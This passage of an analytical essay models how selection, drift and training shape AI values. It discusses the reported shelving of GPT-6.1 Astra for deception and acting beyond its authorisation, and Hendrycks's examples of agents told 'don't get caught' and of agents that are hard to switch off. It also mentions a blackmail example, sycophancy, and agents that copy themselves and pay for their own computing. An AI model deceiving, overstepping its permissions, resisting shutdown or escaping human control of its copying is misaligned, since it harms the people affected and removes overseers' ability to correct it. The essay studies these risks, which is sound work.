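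Even so, these results suggest how capability and values could stay linked within lineages. Developers usually train smaller models on a leading model's outputs to pass on its skills, and the smaller models may also acquire some of its preferences if they share its base. A capable teacher with an unusual value would then have many capable students with the same value, even if the value had nothing to do with the teacher's ability. The effect is weaker between lineages when the data consists of numbers, but Tang and colleagues mention two other groups that passed preferences between model families through ordinary text.

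### Training towards a written target

Developers also change values on purpose. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, to describe how they want their models to behave. Training a new model towards such a document is transmission bias, because it makes the new model's values differ systematically from those of the model it came from.

Suppose three founding lineages score 20, 50 and 80 out of 100 for honesty, and each generation of training halves the gap between a lineage's score and a target of 90. After three generations they will score about 81, 85 and 89. The difference between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 60 points to 7.5, so most of the founder effect is gone. Selection among the lineages can also change average honesty much less, because the variance has fallen to a sixty-fourth of its original value.

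If developers have different targets, each lineage will move towards its own developer's target, and the differences between targets will persist. The documents that set out these targets are then the founders that matter. Ten base models from five companies may represent only five independent choices of values, or fewer if the companies borrow from one another's documents.

This kind of training doesn't work equally well for every value. The constitution for gpt-oss-20b, for example, changed its cheese preferences but not how often it cheated in software repair. The training may also work better on more capable models. Two models might both start with an honesty score of 50 and be trained toward a target of 90. If training moves the more capable model halfway to the target and the other a quarter of the way, they will end up at 70 and 60. Capability and honesty will then be correlated even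 though the developer gave both models the same document.

### Refusing to release a model

A developer can also decide that a finished model's values are not good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model showed more deception than its predecessor, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

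This was selection on values, because OpenAI rejected the model for what it tended to do, although it was better at finishing complex tasks. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had selected against a capability when it slowed the release of the original GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If developers often delay their most capable models for this reason, b, the advantage of being more capable, will be smaller than customer demand alone would make it.

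Such selection could easily be stronger than selection by customers, though one cancelled release can't show how strong it usually is. Suppose developers test 100 candidate models, 40 of which are deceptive, and catch half of the deceptive ones. They release 60 honest models and 20 deceptive ones, so the deceptive share falls from 40% to 25%. A deceptive candidate is half as likely to be released as an honest one. A difference that large would usually outweigh luck even among a handful of lineages, where a 2% difference would not.

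Release tests can also create a link between capability and values. Suppose half of 100 candidate models are highly capable and 40% of each half are deceptive, so that capability and deception are independent. If only the highly capable models can hide their deception, the tests will catch all 20 of the less capable deceptive models and none of the others. Among the released models, 40% of the highly capable ones will be deceptive, compared with none of the rest.

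Whether a cancelled release counts as selection depends on whether one is counting released models or lineages. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, but its lineage could still have successors. OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and continue refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and that work could shape later versions of GPT-6.

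| Event | Counting released models | Counting base lineages |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model towards its written document | Transmission | Transmission |
| A developer shelves a model for its values and retrains the base | Selection | Transmission |
| A developer abandons a base model for its values | Selection | Selection |
| Customers leave for reasons unrelated to the model's traits | Drift | Drift |

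A shelved model could also influence its successors through data. Subliminal learning is strongest when one model is trained on the outputs of another with the same base. If a developer trained a successor this way, the shelved model's tendency to deceive might pass on even if the developer filtered out every deceptive answer.

### Selection among designers

Design and selection overlap in shaping the values of AI agents. Designers can train a model to follow a published document describing the values they want it to have, which has no equivalent in how animals' offspring develop. But designers also do some of the selecting when they decide which models to release or which experimental version to develop further.

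Competition also affects the designers. A company whose models refuse too many requests may lose customers and then have less money to train the next generation. If it revises its document in response, the change appears as transmission even though customers caused it. If it keeps the document and goes out of business, the same pressure appears as selection. Looking only at designers' intentions would miss the influence of customers in both cases.

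Refusing to release a model can hurt a developer for the same reason. Jain said there is "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, during what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls a "heated battle" with Anthropic. A delay like that does little harm if rivals also hold back models that exceed their authority. If they don't, a strict release policy may put a company at a disadvantage among equally capable developers, unless customers or regulators reward it for being careful.

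With only a handful of companies, luck may matter as much as founders or designers. A 2% advantage for lax release policies would make little difference to which of five developers survived. A merger or a failed investment, however, could remove the strictest developer for reasons unrelated to its policy.

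## What independence would mean for arguments that human values erode

If capability and values were independent, rewarding capable agents would not by itself make human-friendly values less common. But the best-known arguments that human values erode depend mostly on the claim that holding those values puts agents at a disadvantage.

### Minds without leisure

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined people uploading their minds by scanning their brains in enough detail to run them as computer programs. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could grow faster than the economy until the average upload earned barely enough to keep running. He described two ways competition among uploads could turn out badly.

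In Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, uploads begin to replace parts of their own minds with services they buy. An upload might stop doing arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module, then do the same with language, and eventually with decisions about its personal life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The result could be a rich and complex economy that no longer contains any conscious beings.

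The workers in "All-Work-And-No-Fun" might remain conscious, but they have given up most of what makes life worth living. A liking for jokes, games, love and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom saw no guarantee that it would still do so in an economy that rewarded only constant, repetitive work.

Bostrom considered the objection that play might survive as a signal. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can sustain one, and an upload might similarly write poetry to show that it has ability to spare. He replied that many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads that reproduce by copying wouldn't need to do. An auditor who could inspect an upload directly might also verify its abilities using fewer resources than such displays require. Bostrom wanted to weaken people's confidence that evolution will keep producing things they value,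 and he didn't predict that either scenario would happen.

Both scenarios require a valued trait to reduce success. If two uploads are equally good at their work but one spends a tenth of its time dancing, then d, the direct effect of a value on success, is negative for a love of dancing. This would be true even if dancers were as common among the most capable uploads as among the least.

The outsourcing case depends on when one measures capability. Uploads that do everything themselves will seem less capable than those that have already rented better modules, and independence would then contradict Bostrom's assumption that outsourcing is more efficient. If one instead measures what each upload could do with the same modules, the two kinds may be equally capable, and the preference for doing things oneself is itself the disadvantage. This second measure is closer to what an agent can do regardless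 of its goals, and on it, independence does not refute either scenario.

### Agents that spread at people's expense

Hendrycks (2023) makes the argument about AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise control which agents survive. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

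Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of humans. Because the definition is so broad, the claim that selection favours selfishness is unsurprising. The claim that the behaviour that spreads best will also be bad for people is more contestable.

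In one of Hendrycks's examples, a responsible company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. He argues that the second agent will generally do better because it can break the law when that is useful, even if it rarely does.

Suppose an illegal shortcut earns 10 and getting caught costs 100. The shortcut pays on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. An agent that estimates this chance well can take the profitable shortcuts and avoid the rest, so it should do at least as well as an equally capable agent that never breaks the law, unless customers find out how it decides and go elsewhere. An agent that estimates the chance badly could easily do worse than the law-abiding one. The law-abiding agent's disadvantage comes directly from its values and probably grows as agents become more capable.

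Self-preservation is another example. A company is more likely to keep an AI that is deeply involved in its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off, even if the two are equally good at their jobs.

Part of Hendrycks's argument depends on a link between capability and values. He suggests that an agent that seeks power will be better at achieving its creator's goals because it will have more resources. If so, power-seeking agents will also tend to be more capable, and competition on capability will favour them. Evidence that capability and values are independent would count against this part of the argument, but not against the examples of law-breaking and self-preservation.

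Hendrycks also relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. He cites the Price equation to show that these conditions can apply outside biology, but he doesn't calculate anything with it. A population of AI agents could meet all three conditions simply because accurate agents spread faster than inaccurate ones. Selection would then certainly occur, but it might not affect values.

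His appendix gives a more precise version, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait evolves by natural selection if it varies, it covaries with how much information individuals leave behind, and successors retain the variation without bias. The covariance must also be "partly due to the causal role" of the trait. This excludes traits that spread only because they happen to accompany capability. Selfishness would meet the condition only if selfishness itself helped agents to spread, so a neutral value would not qualify.

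The conditions in the appendix also require that successors retain the variation without bias. Developers introduce such a bias when they train every new model towards a written document. This doesn't stop selection, but it means the conditions no longer guarantee that selfishness will spread.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A population of AI agents with perfectly stable values could still leave people with less and less control over their lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Wages make up around 60% of US national income, and workers spend much of that money, so companies have a reason to produce what workers want. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably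 content.

If AI can do nearly all of this work, those reasons become weaker. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can keep the loyalty of the army and the elite by sharing out the money. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. It might support its citizens generously, but they would depend on it much more than it depended on them.

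Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals", so their argument does not require AI values to change. In their argument, competition acts on companies and states and removes their reliance on people.

Suppose two companies of equal size use the same AI model. One has people review every important decision and grows by 3% a year, while the other lets the model decide and grows by 5%. After 50 years, the share of their combined business held by the company with human review will have fallen from half to about 28%. The AI's values can't explain the change, because both companies use the same model. The result would be the same even if capability and values were independent and values had no effect on which AI agents succeeded.

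AI values could still help prevent such an outcome. Governments have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. An AI that follows its instructions perfectly removes this check, while one that refused to help suppress peaceful protests would partly restore it. But a government that wanted to suppress protests would prefer the obedient AI. The value that would protect people is therefore likely to put an AI at a direct disadvantage, at least where such governments choose which AIs to use.

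Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. An ideology that badly harms its followers has usually been limited because it needs living followers to spread it. If AI systems could spread it instead, it could do more harm before it died out. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The success of an idea or a personality can therefore be separate from that of any model that carries it.

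*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could replace most people, institutions would still need them. Replacing workers slowly would still weaken the same incentives, but it would give people more time to respond while they still had some influence.

### Useful agents and selfish ones

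Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that worries like Hendrycks's rest on a misunderstanding of what competition rewards. Living things have to find food and avoid danger to stay alive, and natural selection has given them a drive to do so. He thinks selfishness and the desire to dominate also come from this drive. An AI system has no such drive. If its electricity failed, it would stop, and the people who run the data centre would have to restore the supply. People choose AI systems for their usefulness, so Heylighen expects them to become submissive, and even sycophantic, instead of selfish.

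Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms, far too many for any computer to compare, so he thinks an intelligent system needs values to tell it what is relevant. He thinks language models learn these values from human writing, along with their knowledge. He argues that a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

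This argument doesn't show that values vary with capability. If all models absorb much the same values from much the same text, we may learn very little about a model's values from its capability. Selection would also have little variation to act on, which would support Heylighen's case. But users can add variation by giving the same model different instructions, as the companies do in Hendrycks's example of breaking the law.

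Other critics of Hendrycks also emphasise that people do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich, replying to him in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending partly on how much somebody directs it. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers could select AI systems to be helpful and unaggressive, even in a competitive market.

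Hendrycks anticipates this reply in his appendix. He accepts that people do the choosing, but thinks competition often determines what they choose. A company may want a cautious agent and still buy the one that makes the most money, because its rivals will. He therefore regards most commercial AI development as natural selection already. He seems to draw this conclusion too quickly, because a company under pressure can still reject an agent that disobeys, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Hendrycks is right that OpenAI gave something up by doing so, and that a company in a weaker position might have released the model.

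The two sides also disagree less about behaviour than they appear to. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that help an AI spread. If people reward an AI for telling them what they already believe, it may learn to do so even when it could give a more accurate answer. Heylighen calls this submissive and Hendrycks calls it selfish, but both expect flattering systems to spread. The *Moloch's Bargain* experiments, in which some models trained to win over an audience became slightly more misleading, are consistent with both views.

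An AI agent that is useful to one person can also harm another. Heylighen gives the example of an AI that tries to save its user's job by finding information to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent obvious cases like this with better safeguards. But an agent that breaks the law for its owner is useful to the owner in the same way, so selection for usefulness alone would not protect anyone else.

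Heylighen's argument is strongest against the idea that an AI will want power for its own sake. It is weaker against Hendrycks's point about agents that are difficult to switch off. An accounting system, for example, can stay in use for decades without any wish to survive, because replacing it would be too disruptive.

Heylighen's and Hendrycks's predictions differ most clearly for acceptance of correction. On Heylighen's view, users should prefer an agent that stops when told to, so d for this value should be positive. If Hendrycks is right, d should become negative as competition gradually pushes users towards agents that need less supervision. Records of which of two equally capable agents people choose, and how that choice changes as competition grows, could help settle the disagreement.

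### Fifty generations from the same start

Suppose that 90% of a large population of agents are human-friendly, meaning that they tend to protect people's interests. If these agents leave 5% fewer successors than the others in each generation, the ratio of friendly to unfriendly agents after 50 generations will be

9 × 0.95^50 ≈ 0.69

The share is about 41%. The table compares this with the results under other assumptions. In the case where friendliness is rarer among capable agents, half the population starts out highly capable, 80% of these agents are friendly, and all the less capable agents are friendly. Highly capable agents leave twice as many successors as less capable ones.

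| Assumption | Human-friendly share after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| No effect on success, independent of capability, exact copying | 90% on average |
| No direct effect on success, but rarer among capable agents | 80% |
| No effect on success, but 1% of friendly agents' successors lose the value | 54% |
| 5% fewer successors, exact copying | 41% |
| 5% fewer successors, and 1% of friendly agents' successors lose the value | 15% |

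Independence from capability accounts for the difference between 80% and 90% in this example. It does not prevent the larger losses, which come from faulty copying or from values that directly disadvantage the agents holding them.

Friendly agents can grow in number even as their share of the population falls. If unfriendly agents increase by 10% per generation, friendly agents with a 5% disadvantage will increase by 4.5%. Starting from 900 in a population of 1,000, friendly agents will number about 8,100 after 50 generations, while their share will have fallen from 90% to 41%. Bostrom recognised that a group's share can shrink in this way without the group dying out, but still thought it would be a disaster, because the other agents would use resources that could have gone to something worthwhile.

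Even with neutrality and exact copying, the 90% is only an average. With ten equal lineages, nine of them friendly, drift would leave the share of friendly agents at 100% in about nine out of ten histories and at zero in the rest. With a thousand lineages, the share would usually be within about 7 percentage points of 90%.

With ten lineages, a 5% disadvantage only reduces friendly agents' chance of eventually taking over from 90% to about 85%. The 41% in the table applies to a population large enough for luck to average out.

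The first models and their makers matter more under neutrality, when values have no effect on success. If successors also copy values exactly, starting with 95% friendly agents instead of 90% halves the chance that friendliness eventually disappears. If friendly agents instead have a 5% disadvantage in a large population, the same improvement only delays their decline by about 15 generations. Under neutrality, the makers' choices can therefore have a lasting effect, including their mistakes, because competition won't correct them.

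Faulty copying is a separate problem. If 90% of agents were friendly at first and 1% of friendly agents' successors were unfriendly in each generation, friendly agents would become a minority after 59 generations, assuming unfriendly agents never had friendly successors. Bostrom saw that keeping the share steady would require an equally large flow in the other direction. To keep it at 90%, about 9% of unfriendly agents' successors would have to become friendly in each generation, since there are only a ninth as many unfriendly agents.

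Selection could also make up for the loss through copying, but friendly agents would then need to leave about 11% more successors than the rest. Bostrom suggested taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the traits people value, so that those traits would no longer be a disadvantage. A tax that exactly cancelled a 5% disadvantage would make the values neutral under selection, but wouldn't stop the loss through copying. To stop it, the subsidy would have to be large enough to give these minds an advantage, or developers would have to keep repairing their models' values.

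A country that adopted such a policy might also grow more slowly than its neighbours. Bostrom argued that selection would then reappear among countries, and that only a single authority with no outside competitors could prevent this. He added that countries might abandon their protections early if they expected to lose. Values could therefore erode before any country had been outcompeted.

He also warned that such an authority could create new dangers, including a permanent and oppressive world government. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the size of d. If human-friendly values are nearly neutral, better copying and careful choices by the first developers may achieve much of what he wanted without such an authority.

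### If agents come to control their own copying

A value that has no effect on an agent's success under one system of copying can reduce it under another. At present, people make most of the decisions about which models to train and deploy. An agent that wants more copies of itself can rarely do much about it, so this preference probably has little effect on its success.

Suppose that 1% of agents have such a preference. As long as people do all the choosing, the share might stay at about 1%. If agents could then copy themselves, and those with the preference left 20% more successors than the others, they would make up half the population after about 25 generations. The preference itself would be the same as before, but it would have gone from neutral to advantageous. Evidence that it was neutral in the earlier period would not have predicted this.

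Hendrycks expects something like this to happen as AI systems take over the design of later ones. He argues that the systems least constrained by their original programmers would improve fastest and move furthest from what those programmers intended. Boudry is optimistic, but in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) he calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. His comparison with dogs works only while somebody controls the breeding, because feral dogs choose their own mates and nobody selects them for obedience.

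Heylighen's argument has a similar limit, because it relies on people to keep AI systems running and to decide which are useful. An agent that earned money and paid for its own computing would depend on people much less for both. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Selection could act on such agents even if they had no biological drive to survive. If agents that reliably paid their bills kept running and others did not, selection would favour the traits that led them to pay.

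Control over copying could also make generations much shorter. A disadvantage of 0.1% takes about 2,560 generations to reduce the friendly share from 90% to 41%. That would take nearly 1,300 years with two generations a year, but about 15 weeks with one every hour. An effect that people could safely ignore under today's release schedules might therefore become important within months.

Losses during the neutral period also matter, because they make unfriendly agents more common by the time selection begins. If 1% of friendly agents' successors lose the value in each of 50 generations, and friendly agents then face a 5% disadvantage for another 50 with exact copying, their share falls to about 8%. If copying had been exact throughout, their share would have been 41%.

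Agents that controlled their own copying might still try to keep their values from changing. Bostrom suggested that an upload could copy itself before an upgrade and give the copy the power to reverse the change. The copy could then compare the upgraded mind with the original. This might work well for small upgrades, but the copy could have trouble judging a mind much more capable than its own.
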